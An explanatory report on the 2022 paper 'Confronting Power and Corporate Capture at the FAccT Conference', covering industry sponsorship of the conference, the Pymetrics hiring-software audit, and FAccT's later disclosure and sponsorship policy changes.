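# "Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference" (2022): its argument, its proposals and what followed

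## FAccT and its sponsors before the paper, 2018 to 2021

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022) is a research paper by Meg Young of Cornell Tech, Michael Katell of the Alan Turing Institute and P. M. Krafft of the University of the Arts London. It examines the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), where it was published. FAccT is the main academic conference on the harms algorithms do and how to hold their makers to account. Young, Katell and Krafft argue that technology companies had captured FAccT, meaning that a conference meant to scrutinise them had come to serve their interests. Companies paid for the event, paid the salaries of many of its organisers and in at least one case funded and co-wrote the research. In return, the three argue, the companies gained a reputation for ethics and avoided hearing from the people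 their products had hurt. Their main example is a 2021 FAccT paper that audited the hiring software of a company called Pymetrics. Four of that paper's eight authors were Pymetrics employees.

### How FAccT began and who runs it

FAccT grew out of a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. In *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, Hardt and Barocas invited researchers to a meeting on 12 December 2014 to discuss "growing anxieties" about the use of machine learning in employment, health care, education and policing. Similar workshops covered recommender systems, language processing and data transparency. In February 2018 the field held a two-day conference at New York University's law school, under the name FAT*. Benthall explained in _Critical reflections on FAT* 2018_ that the asterisk was a wildcard, meant to show that the conference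 had a broader scope than the earlier workshops.

The conference had company funding from its first year, 2018, when its funders were the MacArthur Foundation, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, Google, Facebook Research and the software company H2O.ai. That year's press release, which is still on the ACM FAccT website, listed 17 peer-reviewed papers, six tutorials and more than 450 expected attendees. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, in 2019 and took its present name in 2020. In 2021 it received 328 submissions, up from 162 in 2019, and accepted 82 of them (ACM FAccT, 2021).

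Two committees govern FAccT. Under ACM FAccT's *FAccT Conference By-Laws* (2023), an Executive Committee of seven to nine people works like a board. It chooses the chairs, manages the choice of location and is responsible for the conference's long-term health. It also appoints sponsorship chairs, who raise the money. The larger Steering Committee advises the Executive Committee, approves its new members and votes on changes to the by-laws. The rules in force until July 2022 set the Steering Committee's size at 25 to 40 members. Since the dispute with Google described below, it has also voted on contested sponsors. Alongside the research papers, the conference has a track called CRAFT (Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency) for critique, workshops and contributions from outside academia.

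### Why companies sponsor computer science conferences

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences rather than in journals, so companies can use conferences to recruit and to see new research early. Sponsoring FAccT in 2021 cost between $5,000 and $75,000. According to ACM FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support*, top-level sponsors received spoken thanks in front of the whole conference, a large logo on the website, eight free registrations and access to a database of attendees who had agreed to share their contact details. Sponsors paid into a general fund, could not buy a place in the programme and had no say over papers, speakers or prizes. The organisers still acknowledged "serious concerns" about the conference's independence and the legitimacy it might confer on sponsors. They wanted the money to keep attendance cheap, and in 2021 it helped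 subsidise registration for people from low- and middle-income countries and pay for internet and carers' grants.

This was common among computer science conferences. For Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, Jaźwińska used the websites of the top 25 computer science conferences to list their supporters between 2019 and 2021. Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were five of the ten sponsors that supported the most conferences, and DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, was a sixth. No non-profit or government agency reached the top ten. The US National Science Foundation was the only non-corporate donor among the most frequent and generous, typically giving $15,000 to $25,000 at a time, while leading companies often gave $50,000 or more. Exact totals are hard to get because many conferences publish only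 sponsors' names or a "platinum" level that covers a wide range of sums.

In *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences*, Wang (2026) collected records for 172 leading conferences from 2000 to 2024 and found 19,124 sponsorships by 3,474 companies. The share of conferences with at least one corporate sponsor rose from under half to over 70% between 2005 and 2009. Fewer than 20% of the companies accounted for 80% of the sponsorships. Sponsorship grew most at conferences in computer vision and machine learning, and little at those in the theory of computation. Wang excluded non-profit sponsors and counted sponsorships rather than dollars. FAccT is not among the 172 conferences, so the study describes only the field around it.

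Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, objected in a comment under the Princeton CITP post that Jaźwińska had shown no evidence that sponsorship amounted to control. In his experience, registration fees covered all the core costs, and company money went to extras such as student travel grants, which a conference could go ahead without. He also suggested that influence might run the other way, with former professors setting the research agenda inside company laboratories. But he made an exception for research on power and the social effects of technology, where he thought academics had to act as a counterweight to industry. FAccT exists mostly for that kind of research. Another commenter pointed out that companies spend far more on hiring researchers than on sponsoring the conferences where those researchers publish, which is a fair reason to worry less about sponsorship and to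 look at other kinds of company influence.

### Four routes of influence

Company influence can reach a conference by four routes, and a rule that blocks one of them may do nothing about the others.

Sponsoring the event is the most visible. Young and colleagues give the sponsors for two of the years before their paper:

| Year | Companies | Foundations and other non-profits |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | DeepMind, Google, Microsoft, Spotify, Twitter | Ford Foundation, Knight Foundation, Luminate, MacArthur Foundation, Open Society Foundations, Schmidt Futures |
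| 2021 | DeepMind, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Twitter | Ford Foundation, Luminate, MacArthur Foundation, Sloan Foundation, Vector Institute |

"Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference" calls companies the "primary sponsors" of FAccT. Companies were five of the eleven sponsors in 2019 and six of eleven in 2021, so the description would have to rest on the amounts they gave, which the two sponsor lists do not include. A $20,000 grant from the Sloan Foundation is on record, *To partially support the 2021 ACM conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency* (2021). It equalled the third-highest price on that year's list.

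Apart from sponsoring the conference, companies also fund the people who write the papers, through grants or salaries. According to a figure Jaźwińska cites, 84% of computer science professors receive at least some industry funding, and a conference that took no sponsorship would still publish their work.

Technology companies also employed some of the conference's organisers. ACM FAccT's _ACM FAT* 2019 Committees_ lists one of the two general chairs, one of the two programme chairs and both tutorials chairs at Microsoft Research, and several track chairs at Google or Microsoft. When Young and colleagues wrote, at least one member of the Executive Committee and at least nine of the Steering Committee gave a technology company as their affiliation. These counts are probably low, because people in this field commonly have two employers and a committee list often shows only one. Microsoft's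 page about the 2022 conference, for example, named nine Steering Committee members as its contribution, among them Solon Barocas, whom ACM FAccT lists under Cornell University.

The last route is control over access to data. Researchers who want to study a company from the inside often have to sign non-disclosure agreements that limit what they can later publish. Employees under similar agreements cannot speak freely to outsiders. Young and colleagues say that such agreements create "silences in the research record". This kind of influence is the hardest to measure because the studies it prevents never appear.

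FAccT's 2021 sponsorship rules dealt almost entirely with the first route. They kept sponsors out of paper selection but did not cover a sponsor's grants, its employees on the committees or the terms on which it released data.

### The disputes, 2018 to 2021

Organised protest against conference sponsors started at privacy conferences and targeted Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. The Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference stopped taking Palantir's money in 2016, after participants pulled out, according to Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding*. In the summer of 2018 a coalition of 15 immigrants' rights, labour and community groups protested against Palantir's $39 million contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, under which the company maintained a database of immigrants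 and their relationships. That September, researchers from Cardiff and Amsterdam withdrew from the Amsterdam Privacy Conference because Palantir was sponsoring it.

Their withdrawal led to a campaign called Funding Matters. It asked the Amsterdam conference to refuse Palantir's money, and it asked computing conferences in general to "develop sponsorship criteria and guidelines that ensure academic independence" and take account of human rights. In 2019 scholars in the United States made a similar demand of the Privacy Law Scholars Conference. In both cases the protesters objected to what Palantir did elsewhere and argued that a privacy conference should not lend it respectability. They did not need to show that Palantir had changed any of the talks.

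Later that year, Young and colleagues turned to industry funding of research into how people use computers. Their group organised a panel and a campaign called "Patron or Poison?" at a conference on computer-supported cooperative work. "Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference" takes an example from the panel's published text. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Jack Dorsey, then chief executive of Twitter, had cited work by the organisation Cortico and a laboratory at MIT as independent evidence, although Twitter had been collaborating closely with both. The worry here is that a company helps to produce a finding and then cites it to lawmakers as an outsider's view.

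FAccT's own crisis began with a dispute at Google. Timnit Gebru, a co-founder of FAccT and co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, left the company in December 2020 in a conflict over "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks of large language models. According to Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts’ exit* (2021), Gebru said Google fired her for refusing to retract the paper or remove her name from it. Google said she had resigned, and its head of AI said the paper "ignored too much relevant research". Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a petition supporting her. In February 2021 Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had publicly defended Gebru. The company said Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and taken confidential documents.

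Mitchell was one of FAccT's four programme chairs that year and Gebru was an area chair, and the conference had accepted the disputed paper. On 26 February, according to Collective Action in Tech (2021), news came out that FAccT would not continue with Google as a sponsor. Michael Ekstrand, one of the two sponsorship chairs, confirmed it in early March. He told VentureBeat (*AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*, 2021) that the Executive Committee thought Google's sponsorship "would not be in the best interests of the community" and would impede the conference's Strategic Plan, a statement of aims from 2019. He told Times Higher Education that the decision was a pause and that Google could be considered the following year on the same terms as anyone else.

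The suspension was narrow. DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google, remained a sponsor, and Ekstrand's fellow sponsorship chair, Bendert Zevenbergen, worked at Google. The pressure Gebru described had also come through her job, not through Google's payments to FAccT, so ending the payments could register a protest but could not protect the next researcher in her position. The committee also had few rules to apply. Its sponsorship statement set out what sponsors could receive, but its only guidance on who could be a sponsor was that the conference welcomed organisations that respected "inclusivity and independence".

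On 9 December 2021 a group from the community wrote privately to the Executive Committee about the direction of the conference. The letter carried nineteen names, including those of Young, Katell and Krafft. At least seven of the nineteen had organised some part of FAccT 2021, among them Lilly Irani, a programme chair, and Alex Hanna, a chair of the CRAFT track, so much of this criticism came from inside. Young and colleagues summarise four complaints:

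- FAccT did not require authors to disclose their funding.
- It accepted work on controversial technologies that lacked any meaningful political analysis.
- It published audits of algorithms that the audited companies had sponsored and their employees had co-written.
- Researchers from predominantly white institutions in the Global North were over-represented.

The list does not include sponsorship of the event, the subject of the quarrel nine months earlier. Both complaints about money concern research funding, and the third of the four complaints fits the Pymetrics audit exactly. The letter remained private, so this account comes from three of the people who signed it.

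### What the Laufer survey can show

Laufer, Jain and colleagues emailed 918 authors, reviewers and organisers from the first four conferences for *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), the only survey that Young and colleagues cite. Sixty replied, or 6.5%, and 42 of them answered the open questions about the main criticisms of FAccT and how to address them. Industry influence was the second major theme in the answers about FAccT as a venue, after the quality of peer review. One respondent wanted more care in how researchers from large technology companies came to hold "key positions in the conference". Another thought that industry could adopt parts of the research in ways that gave harmful systems "a false sense of legitimacy".

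Some respondents wanted companies further away, but one hoped FAccT would find a way "to enable industry to meaningfully contribute", since many good researchers worked there. Young and colleagues quote three of the critical remarks but not this one. Other respondents had the opposite complaint about the conference's politics, describing an ideological approach to research or open disdain for engineers.

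The answers are good evidence that some of FAccT's own authors, reviewers and organisers were uneasy about industry, and they show what the unease was about, but not how common it was. The respondents chose themselves, people with a grievance may have been more willing to reply, and the question asked for criticisms. Laufer and colleagues do not say how many of the 42 mentioned industry, and even all 42 would be under 5% of the people who received the email. Of the 54 who described their politics, two thirds chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian", but without figures for the whole community it is hard to know whether the sample was skewed. The survey is also not wholly separate from the paper that cites it, because Laufer and colleagues thank Meg Young, among others, for helping to develop their research instruments.

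## The 2022 argument and the Pymetrics audit

Young and colleagues turn the unease that the survey recorded into an argument with four steps:

1. Industry money tilts research towards the funder's interests, even when the methods are sound.
2. Technology companies pay for FAccT and employ some of the people who run it.
3. FAccT publishes company-funded and critical papers in the same proceedings, which makes them look equally independent.
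4. Critics who publish, review or organise at FAccT therefore lend credibility to the company-funded work, whether or not they mean to.

The evidence for step 1 comes mostly from medicine, and for step 2 from FAccT's sponsors, committees and receptions. Steps 3 and 4 rest largely on the Pymetrics audit.

### Does industry money tilt findings?

Medical researchers have studied this question for decades. Young and colleagues rely on a 2008 review by Sergio Sismondo, who gathered earlier reviews of company-funded drug trials. He concluded that company sponsorship contributed significantly to the publication of results that favoured the sponsor. The trials could be rigorous, but selective publication, biased interpretation and other choices made around them favoured the sponsor. Other researchers found that favourable results became more common as industry's share of the funding rose. In two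 2004 studies of research presented at annual meetings of medical societies, every industry-sponsored contribution favoured the sponsor.

A record of 100% has more than one possible explanation. A company may pay for a large trial only when it already expects the drug to work, which need not bias the results. It also has little reason to present a failed trial at a meeting, so the audience sees a skewed selection of trials.

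The tobacco industry is a closer parallel to technology companies. Young and colleagues take this case from the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. For decades, tobacco companies gave money, with few instructions, to scientists whose research did not threaten them, such as those studying heredity and cancer. The scientists did not have to falsify their results, which industry lawyers then cited as independent evidence that the link between smoking and disease was uncertain.

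Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this "industrial selection". A company funds researchers who already favour its position and doesn't interfere with their work, and the funding helps their careers. The article also describes how choices in a study's design can affect the result. In one experiment around the 2020 US election, people who stopped using a Meta platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so the researchers did not count the effect as significant. Meta's own research on the benefits of its platform for well-being had used a looser threshold of 0.1. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, so the example shows that the threshold matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that anyone chose it to protect Meta. Bak-Coleman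 and colleagues base their argument on cases like this one and make no measurements of their own.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, measured industry funding and citations, but not bias. They searched the funding acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. FAccT was not one of the ten. The share of papers with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020 and then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another.

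These figures are a lower bound, because a paper written by a company's own staff may not acknowledge any funding. Counting wider ties gives a much higher number. Gnewuch and Ruas cite earlier research that found that 59% of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company.

Funding shares and citation counts can't show whether the money changed a finding. A paper may be highly cited because its authors had more computing power or were better known. To measure bias, researchers would have to compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded papers on the same question, as reviewers of drug trials have done. Young and colleagues cite no such comparison for computer science. Their first step is well supported in medicine and plausible for technology.

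### Organisers and receptions

Young and colleagues cite FAccT's organisers, as well as its sponsors, as evidence that companies were entangled with the conference. They report that some committee members listed affiliations with companies including Google, IBM, Microsoft and Sony. Few organisers came mainly from civil rights or activist groups, and nobody on the Executive Committee did. Some past and present organisers had worked directly with the police or the military.

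Companies also paid for social events. At the 2020 conference in Barcelona, Facebook held a reception in a restaurant that Young and colleagues compare to a wine cave. Google's AI Ethics team rented a flower shop near the venue for the CtrlZ.AI Zine Fair, a day of tables and workshops run by groups such as the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition. Young and colleagues complain that the fair gave Google "a radical valence" among attendees, but they also call it the most successful example so far of FAccT featuring activists. The fair is awkward evidence for their case because Google paid for the kind of participation they want more of.

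All this is good evidence that companies had access to the conference and goodwill within it, but it does not show that they influenced which papers FAccT accepted or what those papers concluded. Young and colleagues offer the Pymetrics audit as evidence of such influence.

### What the auditors did

To set up the Pymetrics software, an employer had its best staff in a job play twelve short games. The software learned how their play differed from other people's and scored applicants by how closely they resembled those staff. Pymetrics claimed that it never released a model that failed the four-fifths rule, a US test for discrimination in hiring.

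*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* describes how Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues checked that claim in the summer of 2020. They called this a "cooperative audit", meaning that outsiders examined the company's system with its permission and on agreed terms. Pymetrics paid Northeastern University $104,465 under the university's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*.

The auditors agreed in advance not to question several of the company's choices:

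- the four-fifths rule as the standard of fairness
- the categories of race, ethnicity and gender, which came from US regulators
- the decision not to test combinations of categories, such as Black men or Asian women
- the practice of testing models for bias after training them, instead of building fairness into the training.

They also did not examine whether the games measured anything relevant to a job, saying that as computer scientists they were not equipped to judge that.

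Within those limits, Wilson and colleagues found that the code applied the rule correctly and did not use race or gender to train the models. They tried to get a biased model past the check by manipulating the training data, but could not. They also found that a Pymetrics data scientist could skip the check and upload a model, because the live system did not repeat the check. The company guarded against this with a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors thought these safeguards were reasonable and concluded that Pymetrics had passed.

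### The four-fifths rule

The rule compares how often a hiring process selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of "adverse impact". If the software recommends 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, the ratio is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80 and it passes. If the rate for Black applicants drops to 38%, the ratio is 0.76 and it fails.

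*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) also requires the gap to be statistically significant, following guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. It uses a standard test in which a score of at least 1.96 means the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between 50% and 38% scores about 1.7 with 100 applicants in each group, which is too low to count, and about 2.4 with 200 in each group, which is high enough.

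Software can pass the rule and still be useless or discriminatory. If it picked applicants at random, it would score close to a perfect 1.0 but be useless. The rule can also miss discrimination against people who belong to two groups, such as Black women. Suppose the software recommended 50% of Black men and white women but only 30% of Black women and white men. If the four groups were the same size, it would score 1.0 on both race and gender, even though it recommended Black women far less often than Black men.

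Young and colleagues object that the auditors accepted the company's definition of fairness instead of challenging it. They argue that products like this one are useful to employers partly as a defense against discrimination claims, and that the audit ignored this. Wilson and colleagues had already addressed part of this criticism. They wrote that regulators themselves had proposed the rule, and that a company could face legal trouble if it gave up some accuracy to meet a standard outside the regulations. This is a fair reason for Pymetrics to use the rule, but a weaker one for outside researchers to agree not to question it.

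### How independent was the audit?

Young and colleagues doubt the audit's independence because Pymetrics paid for it, set its scope and supplied half of the audit paper's authors. Frida Polli, the company's chief executive, was the last author, a place computer scientists often reserve for the senior researcher. Young and colleagues accept that the audit paper's authors disclosed all this, but say disclosure does not settle whether the audit was independent and that even the appearance of a conflict of interest should worry the conference.

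The auditors were unusually open about their terms. Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits* links to the contract, the budget and an agreement by Christo Wilson, the lead auditor, not to work for a competitor of Pymetrics. Under the contract, the company could review findings for 30 days before publication and begin fixing any problems, but it could not edit or block the findings. The four Northeastern researchers also wrote a report without the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. They and Pymetrics agreed to write the FAccT paper together only after the audit was over. In that paper, they state that the company contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results.

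Wilson and colleagues said they accepted payment for the audit because, if only unpaid audits counted as independent, few people could afford to do them and graduate students would end up working for nothing. They arranged the payment as a grant to the university and received all of it before they delivered their findings.

The contract supports most of this account, with some qualifications:

- **Payment.** In their own report Wilson and colleagues describe all payments as "made up-front". Under the contract Pymetrics paid in three instalments, and the last was due up to 30 days after the research ended.
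- **Secrecy.** The auditors did not tell Pymetrics which tests they would run. But the work plan attached to the contract already described experiments with training data made up entirely or almost entirely of white men, so the company knew one kind of test in outline.
- **Confidentiality.** The auditors could publish their results but not the company's code, data or internal manuals. At the company's request they redacted the section of their report that explained how Pymetrics trained its models. This is a small example of the silences that Young and colleagues attribute to non-disclosure agreements.

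Young and colleagues also write that the paper would probably not have been submitted if the results had gone against the company. This is conjecture, and the auditors had the right to publish a negative result and had planned for one. It is more plausible that a negative result would not have appeared as a joint paper with the chief executive, because the two sides agreed on joint authorship after they knew the outcome.

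### What the reviewers knew

FAccT's reviewers did not see authors' names, and in 2021 the conference did not require full funding disclosures at the review stage. Young and colleagues infer that the reviewers may not have known Pymetrics had paid for the audit. But in two places where the published audit paper describes the contract and the grant, Northeastern appears as "Major University", which looks like a placeholder left over from the anonymous version. If so, the reviewers could read that the company had paid, but they could not see that company employees were among the authors.

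Wilson was on FAccT's Executive Committee when the conference accepted the paper. Young and colleagues offer no evidence that he influenced the decision, but the committee appoints the conference's chairs, so readers would want to know about his position.

### How Pymetrics used the audit

Young and colleagues say that Pymetrics used the audit paper's acceptance at FAccT in its marketing and lobbying. They cite a company post about inviting outside experts to examine its code. The post is dated 13 May 2020, when the audit had barely begun and the conference was ten months away. Unless Pymetrics rewrote it later, the post is not evidence that the company used FAccT's approval. It fits better with a clause in the Northeastern University contract that let Pymetrics announce the project for marketing.

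There is better evidence that Pymetrics used the audit in public, including in a discussion of regulation. When Wilson told HR Brew (2022) that Pymetrics had "passed the audit", the article directed readers to the peer-reviewed results on the company's website. Wilson also stressed that he had tested only for bias, not for the platform's validity. In Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, Polli mentioned the Northeastern audit while discussing New York's new law on hiring software. It is less clear how much FAccT added, because Polli cited the university and not the conference. Its main contribution was probably that the audit could be described as "peer-reviewed".

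### What happened to real applicants

Bommasani and colleagues later obtained data on about 4.2 million applications that Pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The combined results easily passed the four-fifths rule. The software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers at Pymetrics had reported similar results.

But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did the same, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. Most applicants did not state their race, which Bommasani and colleagues think led them to undercount the problem. Adverse impact can start an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law. Harver, which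 now owns Pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The 2021 audit could still have been sound within its scope. Wilson and colleagues examined how Pymetrics tested models before release, using a reference group drawn from its own database. They warned that they could not directly check whether this group resembled real applicants, and they did not examine the company's checks on models already in use. The later study shows that knowing only that Pymetrics had passed an audit would have told a reader little about what was happening to job applicants. Brookings similarly concluded, about early hiring audits in general, that auditing would not produce accountability on its own.

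The 2026 study also depended on cooperation from Pymetrics, which supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit, restrict or veto the research. The researchers chose the question, and FAccT published the results. Young and colleagues' concern about who sets the scope is therefore better supported than their suspicion of cooperation with companies as such.

### From one audit to a whole conference

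The Pymetrics paper was one of 82 that FAccT accepted in 2021. Young and colleagues do not count how many of the others had company funding or compare their conclusions. They cite a review by Abeba Birhane and others of four years of papers from FAccT and a related conference, which found that much of the work was abstract and paid little attention to specific harms. This finding does not show that company money influenced what researchers chose to study. Many of them trained as computer scientists and might have written the same papers without company funding.

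The claim that critics lend credibility to company-funded work is also hard to disprove. Rejecting critical papers would look like capture, but if FAccT accepts them, Young and colleagues can say that it is using critics to make the rest of the programme respectable. The argument also applies to their own paper, which appeared at FAccT. They seem aware of the difficulty, since they cite Stefano Harney and Fred Moten's view that academics who criticise the university end up legitimising it.

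A narrower version of the claim is easier to test. Readers of the Pymetrics paper can see who employed its authors, but an employer or lawmaker who hears only that the results were peer-reviewed cannot. A survey could show whether such people are misled.

Young and colleagues disclosed that public research funders paid all or part of Young's and Katell's salaries, and that Krafft's came mostly from a general university fund made up largely of student fees. Young had also been an intern at Microsoft Research within the previous two years. The three reported no financial ties to anyone affected by the paper, but acknowledged a social relationship with the founder of Parity, a competitor of Pymetrics. That relationship matters little for most of their facts about the audit, since readers can check these against the published contract and audit paper. It matters more for their guess about what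 the auditors would have done with a bad result, which nobody can check.

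## What the authors proposed and what the conference did, 2022 to 2026

Young and colleagues asked FAccT to manage conflicts of interest better, make far more room for activists, and bring disagreements into the open. The conference carried out part of the first proposal and less of the other two. Its longest review dealt with whose sponsorship to accept, a question the paper had treated only briefly.

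### Disclosure and a funding registry

The first proposal draws on medicine. Young and colleagues cite guidelines from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. A conflict of interest can do damage even when it is fully disclosed, and the guidelines include disclosure as one of several ways to handle a conflict, along with independent review, protecting students from the conflict and selling shares.

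Young and colleagues also doubt that individual researchers can disclose everything, because universities often pool money across a laboratory or department and a student may not know who pays for their work. They therefore want the ACM to run a funding registry. Laboratories, departments and institutions would report their income in a standard form over many years, and data stewards at the ACM would decide what to publish. Their model is ORCID, which gives each researcher a permanent identification number. A registry could also help measure the share of FAccT papers with company funding, a figure missing from their argument.

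There is no sign that the ACM has built one. Under FAccT's 2026 call for papers, authors need an ORCID number to publish at the conference, but the call includes no similar requirement about their institutions' funding.

FAccT did change what individual authors disclose, and had started before the paper appeared. In 2022 FAccT required authors to name any funding that directly supported their research. It encouraged a longer statement, modelled on those in medical journals, which covers the part that each employer, funder or sponsor played in:

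- designing and conducting the study
- obtaining and collecting the data
- analysing and interpreting the data
- preparing, reviewing or approving the manuscript
- deciding to submit it.

The longer statement also covers financial interests from the previous 36 months, such as grants, consulting fees and board seats, in any organisation the paper might affect. One of FAccT's sample statements describes a company whose legal department helped approve a manuscript and decide whether to submit it. Google's dispute with Gebru involved a similar kind of control.

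FAccT made the longer statement compulsory in 2023, but only in the final version of accepted papers, to keep reviewing anonymous. In August 2026, it still told authors to leave competing interests out of their submissions (FAccT, 2026). Reviewers of a paper like the Pymetrics audit would therefore not learn from the manuscript that half its authors worked for the audited company.

Members of the Executive Committee also made disclosures, in statements prepared in April 2022 (FAccT, 2022). They said that they acted as individuals and had received no instructions from employers or funders, and they listed their funding for the previous three years. The cited page now carries statements from later members, including Meg Young, the paper's first author.

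### Advocates and activists

Young and colleagues wanted many more participants from advocacy and activism, "even a majority". They suggested that FAccT pay activists to join focus groups about what they would want from a conference.

One of their models was a 2022 meeting at the University of Michigan on social media influencers in South Asia and Africa. The programme centred on activists, journalists, politicians and comedians, and academics fitted in around them. One speaker was Gulalai Ismail, a human rights activist whom the Pakistani government had disappeared from a protest in 2019. She credited her release to a social media campaign that trending lists had amplified. She also said the same kind of amplification had spread a video of girls dancing, and that the girls then became targets for murder. Another model, the Resistance AI workshop at NeurIPS in 2020, accepted poems, comics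 and sound art.

Young and colleagues do not think inviting more people is enough. Calling everyone a "stakeholder" implies that they all have equal power, when an activist may be working with people who have more influence and assume they know better. This is a good reason to give activists a say in designing the conference, but a weaker one for an activist majority. Young and colleagues also say little about what a majority would mean for academics who come to publish.

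FAccT took some steps in this direction. It held a community keynote in 2022 and 2023, and its list of 2023 organisers included chairs for "Advocacy Research". But company staff still outnumbered people from civil society among the 2026 organisers. Of the 55 chairs FAccT listed, nine worked for companies and about five for non-profits outside universities, such as Upturn and the Center for Democracy and Technology. One of the five CRAFT chairs worked at Meta. Krafft and Christo Wilson, the lead auditor of Pymetrics, had been on opposite sides of that dispute, and both served as area chairs.

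### Open disagreement

The third proposal draws on agonism, the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's view that conflict is a normal part of politics and that a false consensus always shuts somebody out. To break up the false consensus they saw in FAccT's mixed proceedings, Young and colleagues proposed:

- formal debates about how to achieve fairness, accountability and transparency
- CRAFT sessions inside the main programme
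- keynote speakers who treat the audience as people to organise politically
- a longer agenda for the town hall, including conflicts of interest and personal experiences of harm.

On FAccT's tentative schedule for 2026, CRAFT ran every day, but always in the afternoon or evening and mostly at the same time as papers or tutorials. Only papers were scheduled in the late mornings. An attendee could still go to the whole conference without attending a CRAFT session. There were two panels and no session labelled a debate. The hour-long town hall came at the end of the last day.

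### The sponsor vote and the 2023 review

Members of the Steering Committee were arguing about sponsorship by email in November 2021, before the community's letter of complaint. The committee voted to reject Google and Meta as sponsors of the 2022 conference, but FAccT took $75,000 each from Amazon and DeepMind, Google's sister company. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023), in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, worried that the committee might reject only companies with recent bad publicity and accept other, similar companies.

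The Executive Committee had commissioned the review to consider whether FAccT should take money only from foundations and, if not, what rules it needed for taking money from companies. The committee limited the review to sponsorship of the conference. This excluded sponsored research, although it was the main problem with the Pymetrics audit and the subject of two complaints in the letter.

The review describes Solon Barocas, who worked at Microsoft Research, as "himself conflicted". It counts 18 of the 72 Steering Committee members and two of the six Executive Committee members as having ties to companies that often sponsored FAccT. Seven of the 18 had ties to Microsoft.

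Barocas and Hildebrandt identify six risks of sponsorship, which they think apply to foundations as well as companies:

- It can steer researchers towards questions that suit the sponsor.
- It can distort findings or the way researchers present them.
- It can make the sponsor look more respectable than it deserves.
- It can keep away people who object to the sponsor.
- It can give the sponsor an advantage in recruiting.
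- It can leave the conference unable to refuse a sponsor's demands.

They also give reasons to take company money. It keeps fees down and pays for travel, which matters most to students, civil society groups and people from poorer countries. Sponsors may also pay more attention to research they have helped to fund. Taking money from foundations instead raises similar concerns, because many get their money from technology fortunes and invest in the same companies. FAccT might also divert foundation money from civil society groups that have fewer other sources of funding.

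Barocas and Hildebrandt describe sponsorship as a kind of tax on the companies that contribute most to the problems FAccT studies. The comparison is only partly right, since a company that dislikes the research can stop sponsoring the conference but could not stop paying a tax. Their point about foundations is stronger, and Young and colleagues do not answer it.

In their review, Barocas and Hildebrandt rejected a detailed ethical test for sponsors. They knew of no conference that had written one, and expected any list of rules to exclude the wrong companies, let others through and start legalistic arguments. A company that passed could also advertise the fact. They preferred to leave the chairs some discretion and to state that accepting money did not mean endorsing the sponsor. But they also wrote that rejecting a sponsor signals disapproval. If FAccT is known to turn some companies away,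 people may reasonably assume that it approves of the rest, despite the disclaimer.

Their 22 recommendations follow six that Jaźwińska had made for Princeton CITP in March 2022:

1. Judge sponsors against the conference's values.
2. Publish who gave money, how much, and what they got for it.
3. Keep sponsors away from the content and the choice of speakers.
4. Discuss company funding openly at the conference.
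5. Do not let industry, or any one company, dominate the sponsors or organisers.
6. Look for money from outside the industry.

Jaźwińska wanted conferences to name sponsors early, so that people could decide whether to take part. She gave the example of speakers who pulled out of a 2021 event at UCLA after learning that the Koch Foundation was a sponsor. She did not ask conferences to refuse company money.

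### What the money paid for

FAccT spent $786,500 in 2022. Registration brought in $187,000, sponsors gave $365,000 and the ACM added a one-off $223,000. Companies provided $260,000 of the sponsorship, or 71%, and foundations the other $105,000.

Barocas and Hildebrandt wanted registration fees to cover the conference's essential costs: the venue, streaming, the online platform, event management and the ACM's fee. They put these costs at $386,500, but the items add up to $336,500. The $50,000 difference equals the budget for invited speakers, which they class as inessential, so they may have included the speakers by mistake.

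| | Review's total | Sum of the items |
|---|---|---|
| Essential costs | $386,500 | $336,500 |
| Registration income | $187,000 | $187,000 |
| Shortfall | $199,500 | $149,500 |
| Rise in registration income needed | 107% | 80% |

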